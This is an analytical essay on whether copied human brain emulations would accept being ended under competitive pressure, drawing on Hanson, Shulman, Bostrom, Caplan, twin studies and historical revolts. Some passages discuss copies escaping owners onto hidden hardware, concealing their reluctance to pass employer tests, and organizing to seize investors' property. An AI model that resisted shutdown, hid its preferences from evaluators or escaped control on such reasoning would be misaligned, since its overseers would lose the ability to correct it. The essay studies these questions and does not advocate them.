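How quickly this would happen depends on the size of the advantage. Suppose lineages spend all their earnings on hardware for new copies, each round of earning and copying takes two weeks, and a willing lineage starts as 1 percent of the population. If its growth factor per round is 2.4 times everyone else's, it makes up more than half the population after six rounds, or twelve weeks. If its growth factor is only 10 percent larger, it needs 49 rounds, a little under two years. With a 2 percent advantage,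 it needs about nine years.

The willing lineage's starting share makes less difference. Even if it began as one emulation in a million, the 2.4-fold advantage would take it past half the population in about 32 weeks.

Hanson won't project the age of emulations much beyond a year or two, so a 2 percent advantage might never have time to matter. However, these figures assume that reluctant lineages can keep paying for their hardware as their share of the population shrinks. Workers on subsistence wages could lose that hardware long before a small, compounding disadvantage made them rare.

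### Contracts instead of devotion

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that ordinary contracts, trade and property rights would secure most of the gains that Shulman attributes to shared values. Farmers, for example, have long faced starvation if they couldn't get enough food from their land, and their neighbors didn't need to share their values for the system to work. Emulations could also agree to the terms of a life before it starts. A copy would begin with certain resources, knowing that its life would end when it could no longer pay for it. Hanson accepts that there would be some selection for emulations who accept such terms peacefully, but he thinks this would take much less selection than producing minds devoted to a superorganism.

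Hanson also thinks devotion would have drawbacks. Shared values are common in small groups and much rarer in large ones, just as a brain is better integrated than a family and a firm is better integrated than a nation. He suspects that engineers can't isolate a mind's values in a small file and keep them fixed while everything else changes, because the parts of a large system adapt to local conditions and their values may change with them. Evolution and culture have already been making people loyal to their teams for a long time, and pushing people further would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility.

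His objection about innovation seems the strongest. If a lineage continues only one copy and deletes the others, it loses whatever the others learned, because nobody can easily merge several minds into one. Suppose one plumbing job in 10,000 teaches a plumber a knack that is hard to put into words. A thousand plumbers who all continued, doing one job each a day, would together learn a new knack about every ten days. The emulated plumber who continues only one copy a day would learn one about every 27 years, unless she chose to continue whichever copy had learned something.

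Shulman's training scheme chooses the most successful copy, which helps when every copy is learning the same job. It helps less when a thousand copies do a thousand different jobs, since the copy that is best on average may be worse at each job than the copy that specializes in it. Bostrom suggests in his 2014 book that a superorganism could train separate branches, with one copy learning accounting and another electrical engineering. But each branch adds a copy that doesn't stop at the end of the day and now has its own career to lose.

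A reader of Overcoming Bias argued that shared values would not be enough to make copies accept deletion. A million copies who all believed that the individual comes first would agree with each other and still refuse to be deleted. Shulman's scheme works only if the copies all put the group's needs above their own lives.

Hanson's criticisms are persuasive about very large superorganisms, which Shulman thought might eventually govern the world. The two agree more than they seem to about whether copies would accept being ended, since both expect lineages that refuse short-lived work to lose business to lineages that accept it. Shulman's copy would stop because it wants what its group wants, while Hanson's would stop because it made a deal and has run out of money. Hanson's copy may well still want to live, so his cheaper system relies more on someone enforcing the contract when the copy is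 due to end.

### Casual death and the law

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom gives several reasons why employers might often end copies of emulated workers. Demand for a job might fall, a better template might become available, or an employer might want to reset workers in sensitive positions before they had time to plot. Some jobs might also require little lasting memory. A shop assistant, for example, might need to remember new information for only twenty minutes. A few trainees would run for years with coaches, and the best of them would become templates for millions of new copies a day.

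A typical short-lived copy would remember graduating at the top of its class, taking a holiday, sleeping well and hearing a rousing speech. It would be eager to start work and not much troubled about stopping that evening, because employers would not have selected emulations with "death neuroses", which would be less productive. One objection is that emulations would have ordinary human desires. Bostrom replies that an employer could get quite far toward such a willing workforce just by choosing among the characters that people already have.

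His inference about death neuroses holds only if the dread of being ended makes people work worse. It probably would for many, but a copy that concentrated on its work to avoid thinking about being ended that evening might do very well. Bostrom allows for something similar when he discusses happiness, suggesting that an anxious fixation on doing the job without mistakes might be the most productive attitude. An employer who selected only for output would keep such a copy despite its dread.

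The law would also affect how strongly competition favored willing copies. Bostrom points out that superorganisms would have their greatest advantage where deleting an emulation requires its consent. Suppose a firm needs 1,000 emulated workers and replaces the 100 that become obsolete each month, but must keep running the old ones because none of them consent to deletion. After a year it is paying to run 2,200 emulations, while a rival whose obsolete workers delete themselves pays for only 1,000.

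If owners may delete copies without consent, they can run short-lived copies from reluctant lineages too, and willing lineages are cheaper only by what owners save on guards and spoiled work. If that saving gave willing lineages a 5 percent advantage in each two-week round, they would take more than three and a half years to grow from 1 percent of the population to half. Under a law that forbids deletion without consent, they would have the full 2.4-fold advantage and could reach half in twelve weeks. A law meant to protect reluctant copies could therefore speed up their replacement, unless it also stopped willing copies from consenting to deletion.

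In his 2004 paper, Bostrom considers whether society could prevent emulations who give up everything except work from outcompeting those who keep up hobbies and friendships. The same reasoning applies to emulations who insist on continuing to exist. He thinks it would be impractical to keep ruthless competitors from ever arising, because some people alive today would happily upload, copy themselves and give up leisure. Society could instead use taxes and subsidies to make the lives it values competitive again. He concludes that this would require global coordination, because if only some took part, the others would outgrow them. Bostrom doesn't claim that the bad outcome is likely, only that we have no good reason to be confident of avoiding it.

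Bostrom also points out that being "outcompeted" can mean either running out of resources and dying out, or keeping the same numbers while becoming an ever smaller share of a growing population. Emulations reluctant to be ended could live indefinitely on their capital if they owned enough and their property stayed safe, though Bostrom doubts it would. If it did, most emulations might accept being ended while millions of others, who had never needed to work, did not.

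### Whether copies that escape would do better

Shulman remarks that emulations who cared mainly about themselves would prefer to escape rather than be deleted. If some escaped and made copies, their descendants would inherit that preference, and selection might then produce minds that refuse to be ended. This is a serious problem for Hanson's argument, because the same reasoning leads to the opposite conclusion.

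The answer depends on whether an escaped copy can get hardware and reproduce. A copy that escapes its owner's control but has no hardware to run on leaves no descendants. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of *The Age of Em*, predicts that ending copies would be a huge source of conflict. But it says would-be rebels would have little chance to work out how to save themselves, because their originals would give them only the energy and computing time they needed for their tasks.

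Whether escaped copies spread depends on how many further copies each one starts, on average, before someone shuts it down. If the average is 0.5, each escape leads to about two copies in all, including the first, and the line dies out. If it is 1.5, the line grows, and after ten rounds of copying there are nearly 60 copies for each one that originally escaped. But if the legal population doubled in each round, it would be about 1,000 times its original size by then, and escaped copies would be a shrinking share of the total.

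Hidden hardware would probably exist, so escaped copies might well find somewhere to hide. Hanson expects piracy to be a serious problem. He imagines pirates who steal one copy of an emulation and torture millions of illegal copies into working for them in secret, and he thinks people might use cryptography to conceal uploading and copying where governments had banned them. But a pirate would want obedient workers as much as any other owner, and a copy that escaped to a pirate's computer would still be working for someone else. To start its own line of copies, it would need hardware that nobody else controlled.

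An escape could also harm the escaped copy's relatives. Hanson suggests that lenders might refuse to deal with a whole lineage after one member had deliberately defaulted, and that courts might hold all copies responsible for the crimes of any one. If one in a million of the emulated plumber's 365,000 spurs a year escaped, there would be an escape about every 2.7 years. If each escape cost the lineage a month's income, it would lose about 3 percent of its income on average. The tendency to escape would spread only if the escaped copies multiplied enough to make up for the copies the rest of the lineage could no longer afford.

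Bryan Caplan thinks owners could prevent organized rebellion. On Econlib (2016), he compares emulations to farm animals that people breed for docility. The comparison works as long as owners control which emulations reproduce. If they lost control of even a small part of the hardware supply, docility would no longer help the emulations running there to reproduce.

Selection for escape still wouldn't favor copies that put their own survival first. Suppose a line of escaped copies establishes itself on hidden computers, where space is scarce and searches are common. If none of its members will ever give up a place, they can't replace a tired copy with a fresh one or wipe a machine before the police arrive. A rival line whose members would stop for one another's sake would hide better and grow faster. So selection for escape would give employers reason to worry, because it would favor lineages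 that refuse to work for owners, but within those lineages it would still tend to favor copies that accept being ended.

Copies that hide their reluctance to be ended because they suspect a test might be a worse problem for employers. An employer who discards any copy that objects will keep these copies along with the ones that don't mind being ended. The two kinds would work equally well and cost the same until they had a real chance to escape, so competition wouldn't favor either before then.

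### How few willing people it would take

Much less selection would be needed if many people would already accept these terms. A participant in the reading group *Superintelligence 18* thought it fanciful that employers would select for workers who gave away all their income. The participant argued that the relevant question is whether people would make copies that earn low wages, and that if a large share would, finding them would take little selection.

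Hanson told Gizmodo that the wage for a job should fall to the cost of hardware, plus each copy's share of training costs, plus whatever it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for the job. So two willing lineages in each trade might be enough to push wages that low, provided that they compete. *The Age of Em* assumes that they would. In a passage that Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson assumes that enough emulations are willing to copy themselves and that they have not organized to avoid competing. He expects most emulations to be copies of the best few hundred humans, according to MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*.

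The few hundred people chosen from eight billion would have to be extremely good at their jobs as well as willing to be ended. Suppose an employer has a million candidates, their ability follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points, as IQ scores do, and willingness is unrelated to ability. If only some of the candidates would accept being ended, the best of those will on average be less able than the best of the whole million.

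| Share of candidates who would accept being ended | Number willing among a million | How far the best willing candidate falls short |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 100,000 | 7 points |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 15 points |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 24 points |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 35 points |

An employer who could get 2.4 times as much work from each computer would probably accept a loss of 7 points in most jobs. A loss of 35 points would be much harder to accept in work where the best people are far better than the merely good, and employers might then prefer to hire a brilliant lineage that is reluctant to be ended and pay for its copies to retire. Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. About a third of philosophers think they would survive teletransportation, which makes one in ten seem possible. But a spur has to stay calm when it actually stops, and the Tibetan monastics' fear of death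 suggests that far fewer people could do that than would expect to.

A person's willingness to make copies is also a poor guide to whether those copies would accept being ended. Another participant in the reading group suggested that the easiest people to recruit would be egoists who did not identify with their copies, and so might agree to almost anything that would happen to them. But each copy would also be an egoist, and would care no more about the original than the original cared about it. An employer who chose lineages by how readily the originals consented would therefore get some of the copies least likely to agree to end.

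## Whether copies would give up their lives for one another

Unlike an egoist, a generous copy might think of its ending as death and still accept it for the sake of the other copies or a shared cause. Parents and soldiers have sometimes made that choice. So even if Caplan is right that every spur is a separate person, and the spurs agree with him, some of them might still be willing to stop. Shulman (2010), in *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, compares groups of such copies to social insects and to the cells of a body, which die in enormous numbers for the rest of their colony or body. The comparison rests on sound evolutionary theory, but a newly copied human brain hasn't been through the evolution that produced this behavior in insects and cells.

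### Hamilton's rule for exact copies

In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton explained how natural selection can favor an animal that helps its relatives at its own expense. The relatives may carry the same genes as the helper, including any gene that made it help, so that gene can spread even if the helper dies. Tornero, Sánchez-Romera and colleagues (2017), in *Altruistic Behavior among Twins*, give the rule as:

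C < r × B

Here C is the number of offspring the helper loses, B is the number the recipient gains, and r is their relatedness, the share of genes they have in common by descent. For full siblings r is one half, and for first cousins it is one eighth. Suppose an animal can expect to have two offspring. If it dies to save one full brother with the same prospects, C is two and rB is one, so selection works against the sacrifice. If it dies to save three such brothers, rB is three, and selection favors the sacrifice. For exact copies r is 1, so selection favors helping whenever the recipients gain more than the helper loses, as when one copy dies to save two others.

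An emulation's equivalent of offspring is the further copies that its earnings pay for. Suppose a tired copy gives up its computer to a fresh copy from the same template, which gets 2.4 times as much work done. The fresh copy can pay for 2.4 copies for every one the tired copy could have paid for, so selection favors the exchange. It would do so even if the fresh copy did only 10 percent more work. If the two were emulated sisters instead, the fresh one would have to do more than twice as much work, because the relatedness between sisters is only one half. A spur that will stop at five o'clock anyway will never pay for any copies of its own, so C is close to zero, and selection would favor its giving up the last hour for almost any gain to its lineage.

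A copy that destroyed itself to save another would help its lineage very little, since the owner could have restarted the other from a recent backup. Dying to protect the template, or the lineage's credit with its lenders, would help the lineage far more. Selection would therefore make copies more willing to die to save their lineage money than to save another copy's life, which is nearly the opposite of what we admire in people.

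### Cells and insects that die for the rest

Nearly all the cells in a human body descend from one fertilized egg and have the same genes. Tens of billions of them die every day, many by a built-in process in which the cell takes itself apart. A skin cell can get its genes into the next generation only by helping the body have children, so resisting this process would not help pass them on.

Some insects are almost as selfless. Aphids can reproduce without mating, so a colony of the Japanese species *Nipponaphis monzeni* can consist largely of clones living inside a gall, a hollow growth on a tree. In 2003 Utako Kurosu and colleagues reported that when a caterpillar bores through the gall's wall, young soldiers gather at the hole, squirt out much of their body fluid, and stir it with their legs until it hardens into a plug. Many die, and some seal themselves outside.

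Cheaters can spread when helpers are no longer related to those they help. The cells of the slime mold *Dictyostelium discoideum* live separately in the soil until they run out of food. Then tens of thousands gather and form a small stalk with a ball of spores on top. About a fifth of the cells die to make the stalk, which gives the others a better chance of reaching fresh food. In 2011 Jennifer Kuzdzal-Fick and colleagues grew these cells for about thirty rounds, mixing them each time so that neighbors were rarely related. Mutants that avoided joining the stalk spread, including some that could not build a stalk without normal cells. In the wild, neighbors are usually close to clones, so a cheater mostly meets copies of itself, and a group of cheaters that can't build a stalk alone produces hardly any spores.

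A lineage that starts all its copies from one template each morning has similar protection. A spur that turns selfish in the afternoon can pass this on only if someone saves its state as a new template. Copies that ran for years and made copies of their own would be more like the mixed slime molds. They would all descend from one person's brain, but copying an emulation also copies whatever it has learned since. Two copies that split twenty years ago might feel very differently about sacrifice. The r in Hamilton's rule has to measure how far they share whatever makes the helper help, so it would be below 1 for these two.

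### A brain that evolved among relatives

Hamilton's rule predicts what selection will produce over many generations, but an emulation would start with a human brain, which has not undergone selection for living among copies. The soldier aphid's ancestors lived among clones for a very long time, whereas no human has ever met a copy of themselves. People also can't perceive relatedness directly. They seem to judge it from cues such as who they grew up with and who looks like them, and a copy would give mixed cues. Two copies would have the same face and remember the same childhood, but neither would remember growing up with the other.

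Identical twins are the closest human case to copies. Segal and Blozis (2002), in *Psychobiological and evolutionary perspectives on coping and health characteristics following loss*, report that identical twins occur in about one in 250 births, apparently at random, and do not propose that people evolved any special response to a genetically identical person. They expect twins to care about each other through the same general mechanisms as other relatives, only more strongly. Early emulations would have to rely on those mechanisms too, at least until selection among lineages had time to change them.

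### How much twins would do for each other

In *Cooperation and competition between twins*, Segal and Hershberger (1999) had 59 identical and 37 fraternal twin pairs, aged 10 to 82, play a Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. The identical twins cooperated more often and more continuously.

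Cooperation between twins in this game is weaker evidence of devotion than it sounds. Suppose two cooperators earn 3 points each and two exploiters earn 1 each, while someone who exploits a cooperator earns 5 and leaves the other with nothing. A player who valued her twin's points only 70 percent as much as her own would still always cooperate, so cooperation doesn't show that she values them equally. A completely selfish player might also cooperate to keep a good partner for later rounds, but that motive wouldn't apply to a spur (a short-lived copy) in its last five minutes.

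Results from children are less clear. Loh and Elliott (1998), in *Cooperation and competition as a function of zygosity*, tested 31 identical and 24 fraternal twin pairs aged seven to nine in Singapore and found that the two groups behaved differently. But according to *Cooperative and competitive attitudes*, the identical twins in that study were not more cooperative than the fraternal twins.

Tornero and colleagues interviewed 1,443 twins from the Spanish region of Murcia by telephone and asked them directly about dying for their twin. The twins' average age was 56. *Sharing genes fosters identity fusion and altruism* (Vázquez, Gómez and colleagues, 2017) reports answers to related questions from three samples from the same registry. The table gives average answers on scales from 0 (complete disagreement) to 10 (complete agreement).

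| Question | Identical twins | Fraternal twins |
|---|---|---|
| Would sacrifice their life to save their twin's | 7.91 | 7.44 (same sex) |
| Feel one with their twin | 7.81 | 6.86 (same sex) |
| Would do more for their twin than for their parents | 6.00 | 5.01 |
| Would do more for their twin than for their children | 3.86 | 2.97 |

Identical twins are twice as closely related as fraternal twins, which by Hamilton's rule should halve the benefit needed to justify a sacrifice. Yet their average willingness to die for their twin was less than half a point higher. Women averaged 8.21 and men 7.14, so sex made more than twice as much difference as whether the twins were identical or fraternal. Believing they were identical also made little difference. The 152 identical twins whose families had wrongly thought they were fraternal averaged 7.86, close to the 8.03 of those whose families had it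 right. Simply learning that another mind is your exact copy may therefore add little to the closeness you already feel.

The answers about children count against the idea that copies would be devoted to each other above all. An identical twin is a closer genetic relative than a son or daughter, but most of these twins would not put their twin before their children. Many were past the age of having children, and Vázquez and colleagues think that younger twins might answer differently. But emulations would seldom face this choice, because two copies of a mother love the same children. When a spur stops, the children still have a mother, so the spur lacks one of the strongest reasons a parent can have to stay alive.

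### When a twin dies

Studies of bereaved twins use grief as a measure of attachment. Segal and Bouchard (1993), in *Grief Intensity Following the Loss of a Twin and Other Relatives*, surveyed 49 identical and 19 fraternal twins whose twin had died. The identical twins grieved more than the fraternal twins, and the average rating across all the twins was higher for grief over their twin than for grief over a mother or father.

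Segal and Blozis later studied 397 bereaved twins, including some of the same people, using a grief scale on which 7 means total devastation, to the point of suicide. Identical twins rated their grief in the first month or two after the death at 5.93 on average, and fraternal twins at 5.47. A separate group rated their current grief, typically several years after the death, and averaged 4.73 for identical twins and 3.90 for fraternal twins. About half of these twins joined the study through support groups for people who had lost a twin, so they may have been grieving more than most bereaved twins.

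Swedish health records avoid that problem. Song, Larsson and colleagues (2020), in *Risk of psychiatric disorders among the surviving twins after a co-twin loss*, followed 4,528 people who lost a twin between 1973 and 2013. They compared many of these twins with their other siblings, who had lost the same person. Surviving identical twins received a first psychiatric diagnosis at 2.45 times the rate of those siblings, and fraternal twins at 1.29 times. The figure for identical twins rests on only 53 diagnoses, so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.6 to 3.9. Some of the increase may also be genetic, because an identical twin shares any inherited weakness that contributed to the death. But fraternal twins are no more closely related than other siblings, so their higher risk probably comes from having grown up side by side.

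Grief this strong is good evidence of love, and people do sometimes die for those they love. But it also counts against the idea that copies would treat one another as interchangeable. When an identical twin dies, the survivor has the same genes, but evidently takes no comfort in that. If emulations became as close as twins, ending one copy might leave the others unfit to work. A lineage that ended copies every day would have good reason to keep them from getting to know each other.

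Hanson has remarked that twins often strive to differ from each other, and there is a hint of this in the Murcia interviews. Among fraternal twins, men were less willing to die for a twin brother than for a twin sister (7.02 versus 7.61), and Tornero and colleagues suggest that rivalry between brothers may be a reason. Copies would have more to compete over than twins do, since they would start out with the same job, friends and husband. In a passage of *The Age of Em* quoted on Econlib, Hanson expects copies that made a plan before splitting to feel like the same person, and copies that openly disagree to feel more like different people, so he thinks lineages might discourage open disagreement. Discouraging it would be easy enough with a spur carrying out its own plan from the same morning, but much harder with two copies who have wanted the same promotion for years.

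### Feeling one with a group

People also die for comrades who are not related to them. The psychologist William Swann and his colleagues attribute this to identity fusion, a visceral feeling of being one with a group. In experiments published in 2010, they asked Spanish students to imagine that a runaway trolley was about to kill five other Spaniards, and that they could save them only by jumping in front of it. About three-quarters of the students who felt fused with Spain said they would jump, compared with about a quarter of the rest.

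In a second set of experiments, published in 2014, more than 90 percent of participants agreed that sacrificing oneself was the moral course, but only those who were strongly fused with their country tended to choose it. They still cared about their own survival, but they cared more than the others did about saving the group. When the researchers hurried participants, strongly fused people became more willing to die and weakly fused people became less willing. If emulations are similar, a lineage could get a copy to sacrifice itself without removing its wish to live, by giving it something it wanted more.

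Copies might easily fuse with one another, that is, feel that they are one. Whitehouse, Jong and colleagues (2017), in *The evolution of extreme cooperation via shared dysphoric experiences*, argue that sharing painful experiences is a powerful cause of fusion, and a copy would remember every painful event in its original's life. In one of their eight studies, people imagined meeting either someone who had shared an experience that shaped them or a long-lost sibling. They felt more than twice as fused with the person who had shared the experience, but were willing to give up slightly more money for the sibling.

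The feeling may also fade, as the title of *Shared dysphoric experiences activate identity fusion, but not forever* (2025) indicates. This would matter less for spurs than for soldiers, because an owner could save the template when the feeling was strongest and start every copy from that moment.

The best-known evidence from real fighters comes from the Libyan uprising of 2011. Whitehouse, Brian McQuinn and colleagues surveyed 179 members of revolutionary battalions and published the results in 2014. Most felt fused with both their battalion and their family. When they had to choose between the two, 45 percent of frontline fighters chose the battalion, compared with 28 percent of those in supporting roles. These men had risked their lives, which makes their answers more convincing than those of students. But we can't tell from the survey whether fusion sent them to the front or whether fighting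 there made them feel fused, and it left out fighters who had died.

### Saying and doing

Whitehouse and colleagues acknowledge that all eight of their studies relied on what people said about themselves, since testing whether participants would really die would be unethical. One of the studies suggests how much this may matter. Among 564 practitioners of Brazilian jiu-jitsu, fusion with the club had a correlation of 0.54 with saying they would risk their lives fighting for it, but only 0.25 with willingness to give the club prize money they might win. In 2023 Anders Varmann and colleagues pooled the research on fusion and found that it predicts support for extreme acts on a group's behalf, but pooling studies of what people say can't show what they would do.

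Trolley questions may be especially poor guides to behavior. In 2018 Dries Bostyn and colleagues told students that five mice were about to get an electric shock, and that pressing a button would send it to a single mouse instead. No mouse got a shock, but the students didn't know that. Their answers to trolley questions on paper did not predict whether they pressed the button.

Some people do sacrifice themselves for others. In Vietnam, where about 2.7 million Americans served, dozens of American soldiers received the Medal of Honor for covering a grenade with their bodies. Few of the others had the chance, so we can't tell how many would have done the same. But a soldier facing a grenade has seconds to decide and can see the friends he will save. A spur has hours to think about its ending, and stopping five hours early would save its lineage about $11 if an emulation costs $20,000 a year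 to run.

Japan's kamikaze pilots are a closer match, because they knew roughly when they would die. Nearly 4,000 airmen died in these attacks in 1944 and 1945, which shows that thousands of people can be brought to carry out a scheduled death. Many had formally volunteered, though often under pressure that made it hard to refuse, and they were defending a country that was losing a war. Not everyone complied. Tomoji Sasaki, an army pilot, flew nine missions on which his commanders wanted him to die, and he survived them all.

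Copies doing ordinary work would lack most of the conditions that make people willing to die for a group. In Whitehouse and colleagues' mathematical model, groups had between 4 and 12 members, and shared hardship increased cooperation most when groups competed directly. They think a readiness for self-sacrifice would be too harmful to the individual to last in good times. In one of their studies, Americans were more willing to help after a terrorist attack than after a natural disaster. A million copies drafting contracts would be a very large group with no enemy. Their owner could invent one, but copies that discovered the lie might no longer be willing to give up their lives.

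Employers might not want copies to be devoted to one another. Hanson's *Cooperate or Specialize* argues that copies of one person would have stronger reasons to cooperate than family members do, and that firms and cities would be wary of them for that reason. He says industrial economies had to weaken family clans, partly because relatives favored each other over better-qualified strangers. A copy willing to die for its lineage might also falsify an invoice for it, or help hide another copy that didn't want to stop running.

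## Whether competition could override a wish to live that remained

An owner can halt a copy without asking it, so competition could also end minds that still want to live. The copy only has to be unable to prevent this, even if it doesn't believe that it will survive in another copy or think its lineage is worth dying for. Shulman and Hanson argued in November 2008 about whether owners could count on copies being unable to prevent it.

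### The Alices and the Bobs

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts and comments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, had doubted that emulations with ordinary human drives would tolerate slower biological humans trading them like goods for even a week. Shulman thought the emulations would be even worse off, because their owners would also be killing them for debt.

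Shulman imagined a Google server farm that runs millions of copies of an emulated programmer, Alice, who is an expert in one programming language. When a new language replaces it, investors train copies of another emulation, Bob, in the new one. The Bobs do the work for less, so the Alices can no longer pay for their hardware, and they know Google will soon evict them. Shulman asked whether they would comply peacefully, or use politics and violence to get the money they needed to keep running. They might easily find allies, since nearly everyone else in this economy would expect to be evicted too when a retrained rival arrived.

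Competition keeps the Alices' wages near subsistence, so most of the profit from their skill goes to whoever paid for the scanning, training and hardware. The investors own nearly everything, but the emulations outnumber them and have the abilities and, if some of them are soldiers, the weapons. Shulman concluded that the emulations would probably seize the investors' property unless the investors could reliably make them obey to the point of self-sacrifice, either by force or by controlling what they wanted. Anyone with that much control could also use it to take over the world.

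Hanson replied the next day that his scenario didn't require unusually obedient people. He wrote that people with ordinary personalities had accepted genocide, mass slavery, the starvation of the poor, and the killing of slaves and old people who could no longer work, when they lived in poor cultures that supported these practices. Most of those cultures were not totalitarian. "When life is cheap, death is cheap as well," he wrote, and he called our own attitudes a luxury of the rich.

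Hanson also expected lenders to foresee the danger. He suggested keeping track of the hardware, choosing emulations with peaceful records, and making sure that large groups of copies don't become obsolete together. Other copies of Alice could also own the computers and do the halting themselves. He didn't know which method would work best, but he was willing to bet that something would work.

In the comments, Shulman agreed that such methods could work, but said that Hanson's scenario depended on them and that whoever had them could do much more than collect debts. Hanson answered that repossessing hardware, as lenders now repossess cars, and checking whether job candidates had peaceful work histories were nowhere near enough to produce a world dictatorship. Neither argument required the Alices to have stopped wanting to live. Hanson's reply makes two claims, that people in poor cultures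 accept death and that lenders could manage those who don't, and the historical evidence for the second is much better.

### Revolts aboard slave ships

Mass slavery is on Hanson's list, and historians have counted how often its victims fought back at sea. *The Costs of Coercion* (Behrendt, Eltis and Richardson, 2001) found that about 8.6 percent of slave ships returning to the French port of Nantes had experienced a revolt or an attack, and estimated 8 to 10 percent for voyages in general. The Wilson Quarterly's *Resisting Slavery* summarizes a separate article by Richardson, who counted 392 shipboard revolts in data on more than 27,000 voyages. That is about 1.5 percent, close to the 2 percent that PsyPost's *The collective action problem helps explain lack of revolts* describes as the most reliable estimate. The lower figures probably come from missing records, since Richardson thought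 that up to 10 percent of eighteenth-century ships might have had a revolt.

Whichever figure is right, most voyages had no recorded revolt. But the captives seem to have fought when they had some chance of winning. Almost two-thirds of the revolts happened in African waters, where escape was still conceivable. Revolts were also more likely on ships carrying women and children as well as men. According to Behrendt, Eltis and Richardson, crews thought women were docile, put fewer restraints on them, and often kept them near the weapons. If the captives had accepted their situation, it's hard to see why fewer restraints would have led to more revolts.

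Even so, nearly all revolts on slave ships ended in death or recapture, and African slavers seized some of the few ships that got back to the coast and resold the people aboard. Taylor (2009), in *If We Must Die*, describes nearly five hundred rebellions. Crews crushed most of them quickly, but in a few the captives took the ship and returned to freedom.

Marcum and Skarbek (2014), in *Why didn't slaves revolt more often during the Middle Passage?*, explain the voyages without revolts without assuming that the captives accepted slavery. All the captives would gain from overthrowing the crew, but those who fought would risk torture and death, so each had a reason to leave the fighting to others. Revolts should therefore be less common in larger groups, where one person's help matters less. In data on 5,946 voyages between 1750 and 1775, revolts were more common on ships with fewer captives,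 even though a larger group should have found it easier to overpower the crew. Revolts were also more common when the captives shared a language and culture, and captains bought people from different regions to keep them from organizing.

### Whether the Alices could organize

By this reasoning, having millions of Alices should make a revolt unlikely, but they would also have more in common than any group of people in history. Suppose they all start from the same template and learn of the eviction at the same moment. An Alice who decides to wait for the others to act can be fairly sure that they are making the same decision, in which case nobody will act. Letting others take the risk, which is sensible among strangers, is therefore a poor plan among near-identical copies.

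*Rational choice round robin and rebellion* describes another obstacle. Even people who are all willing to join a revolt would rather follow than lead, because the leaders of a failed rebellion are punished most harshly. The Alices might avoid this too, if they all thought of the same obvious moment to begin. But two copies that had worked on different projects for years would be much less predictable to each other, and a spur running alone on a machine with no network connection would have nobody to conspire with.

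Unlike a ship's captain, owners could halt every Alice at once, before any of them knew that the Bobs existed. The Alices would need time to revolt after learning of an eviction, and the law or the loan contract might not guarantee them any. But programmers who follow their industry would probably guess what was coming, and might act earlier because they expected no warning.

Resistance can matter even when it fails. Richardson found that the danger of revolt led traders to take precautions such as doubling their crews, which made voyages more expensive. By his estimate, this spared about a million Africans from being shipped, while at least 11 million were forced aboard. Traders also tried to avoid buying captives from Upper Guinea, the source of only 10 percent of the captives but 40 percent of the revolts. So the people who rebelled made it less likely that others from their region would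 be shipped.

Lenders would likewise finance fewer copies of a rebellious lineage. That would give the Alices a strong reason to accept death without resisting if they wanted the lineage to be large. But an Alice who cared mainly about her own life would lose nothing by making future Alices less likely, and might even think they were better off not being created.

### Starvation without a revolt

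Famine resembles eviction more closely than slavery does, because its victims die when they can't pay for food, and nobody has to kill them. Two to three million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943, and the economist Amartya Sen, who saw it as a child, has written of people dying in front of well-stocked food shops. This is probably the best evidence for Hanson's view, since so many people starved with food close by.

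Famines are not always so peaceful. In Ireland, the number of people sent for trial almost doubled between 1845 and 1847, as the potato crop failed and hungry people stole food and livestock. Historians have often found that looting and riots come early in a famine and fade as it gets worse. By the time people have the least to lose by fighting, many are too weak to fight, and they have sold what they owned or scattered in search of food. An emulation facing eviction would stay as strong and clear-headed as ever until its last minute. If physical weakness is a large part of why starving people don't revolt, the comparison with famine makes emulations look more passive than they would be.

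Hanson is right that some poor societies accepted certain deaths. The ethnographer Waldemar Bogoras, who lived among the Chukchi of northeastern Siberia around 1900, described old and sick people who asked their relatives to kill them. By his account, they could not easily withdraw the request, because everyone feared that the spirits would punish a broken promise. But even there, the community held people to a choice they had made earlier. Those who asked were also often in pain or unable to keep up, while Alice is healthy and her only problem is an outdated skill.

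Genocide is the weakest item on Hanson's list. The Nazis told people arriving at Treblinka and Sobibor that they were going to shower, which would have been unnecessary if the victims had accepted death. The prisoners whom the guards kept alive to work knew the truth. In 1943, as fewer transports arrived, they realized that the guards would kill them when the work ran out, and they revolted in both camps. About 300 escaped from Sobibor, and perhaps 50 of them survived the war. Their situation was more like that of the Alices than anything else on the list, because they were workers who could see that they would soon not be needed.

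People can also comply at the end without having accepted death, so a lender who watched only the last few minutes would wrongly conclude that they didn't mind dying. Roughly one in ten of the prisoners executed in the United States since the 1970s had given up their appeals. Most of the others fought in the courts for years, but the great majority then walked to the execution chamber without a struggle.

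### Workers who cannot quit

In a 2016 Econlib post, Bryan Caplan expects owners to use the fear of death to make emulations work. He argues that most people wouldn't regard emulations as human, so the law wouldn't protect them. The first owners would decide whom to copy and under what conditions, and would choose whatever paid best, which he thinks would usually be slavery. An owner could give a few dozen copies of a worker life-or-death incentives to do well and see what they achieved. The owner could then demand the same from every other copy and inflict horrible pain on any that fell short. Caplan considers this a splendid outcome for humans because he doubts that emulations would be conscious.

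Hanson answers that threats of pain seem to help only with the most routine physical labor, and that workers who have to be creative, think carefully or inspire others need different motives. He compares emulations to the few hundred most productive people alive today, and doubts that torture would make those people more productive in the long run. Caplan replies that he does expect this, if they aren't free to quit. He thinks Hanson is relying on research about employees who can leave. His counterexample is the Soviet nuclear program, whose leading scientists worked "in the shadow of death", couldn't flee, and quickly built Stalin a bomb.

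The Soviet case is weaker evidence than Caplan suggests. Spies had given the program a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and the bomb the Soviets first tested in 1949 was largely a copy. The government also gave its leading scientists money, cars and country houses, and many of them wanted their country to have the weapon after a terrible war. Fear may have made them work harder, but nobody can tell how much it sped up the program. The case does show that frightened people can do difficult technical work, which counts against the strongest version of Hanson's claim.

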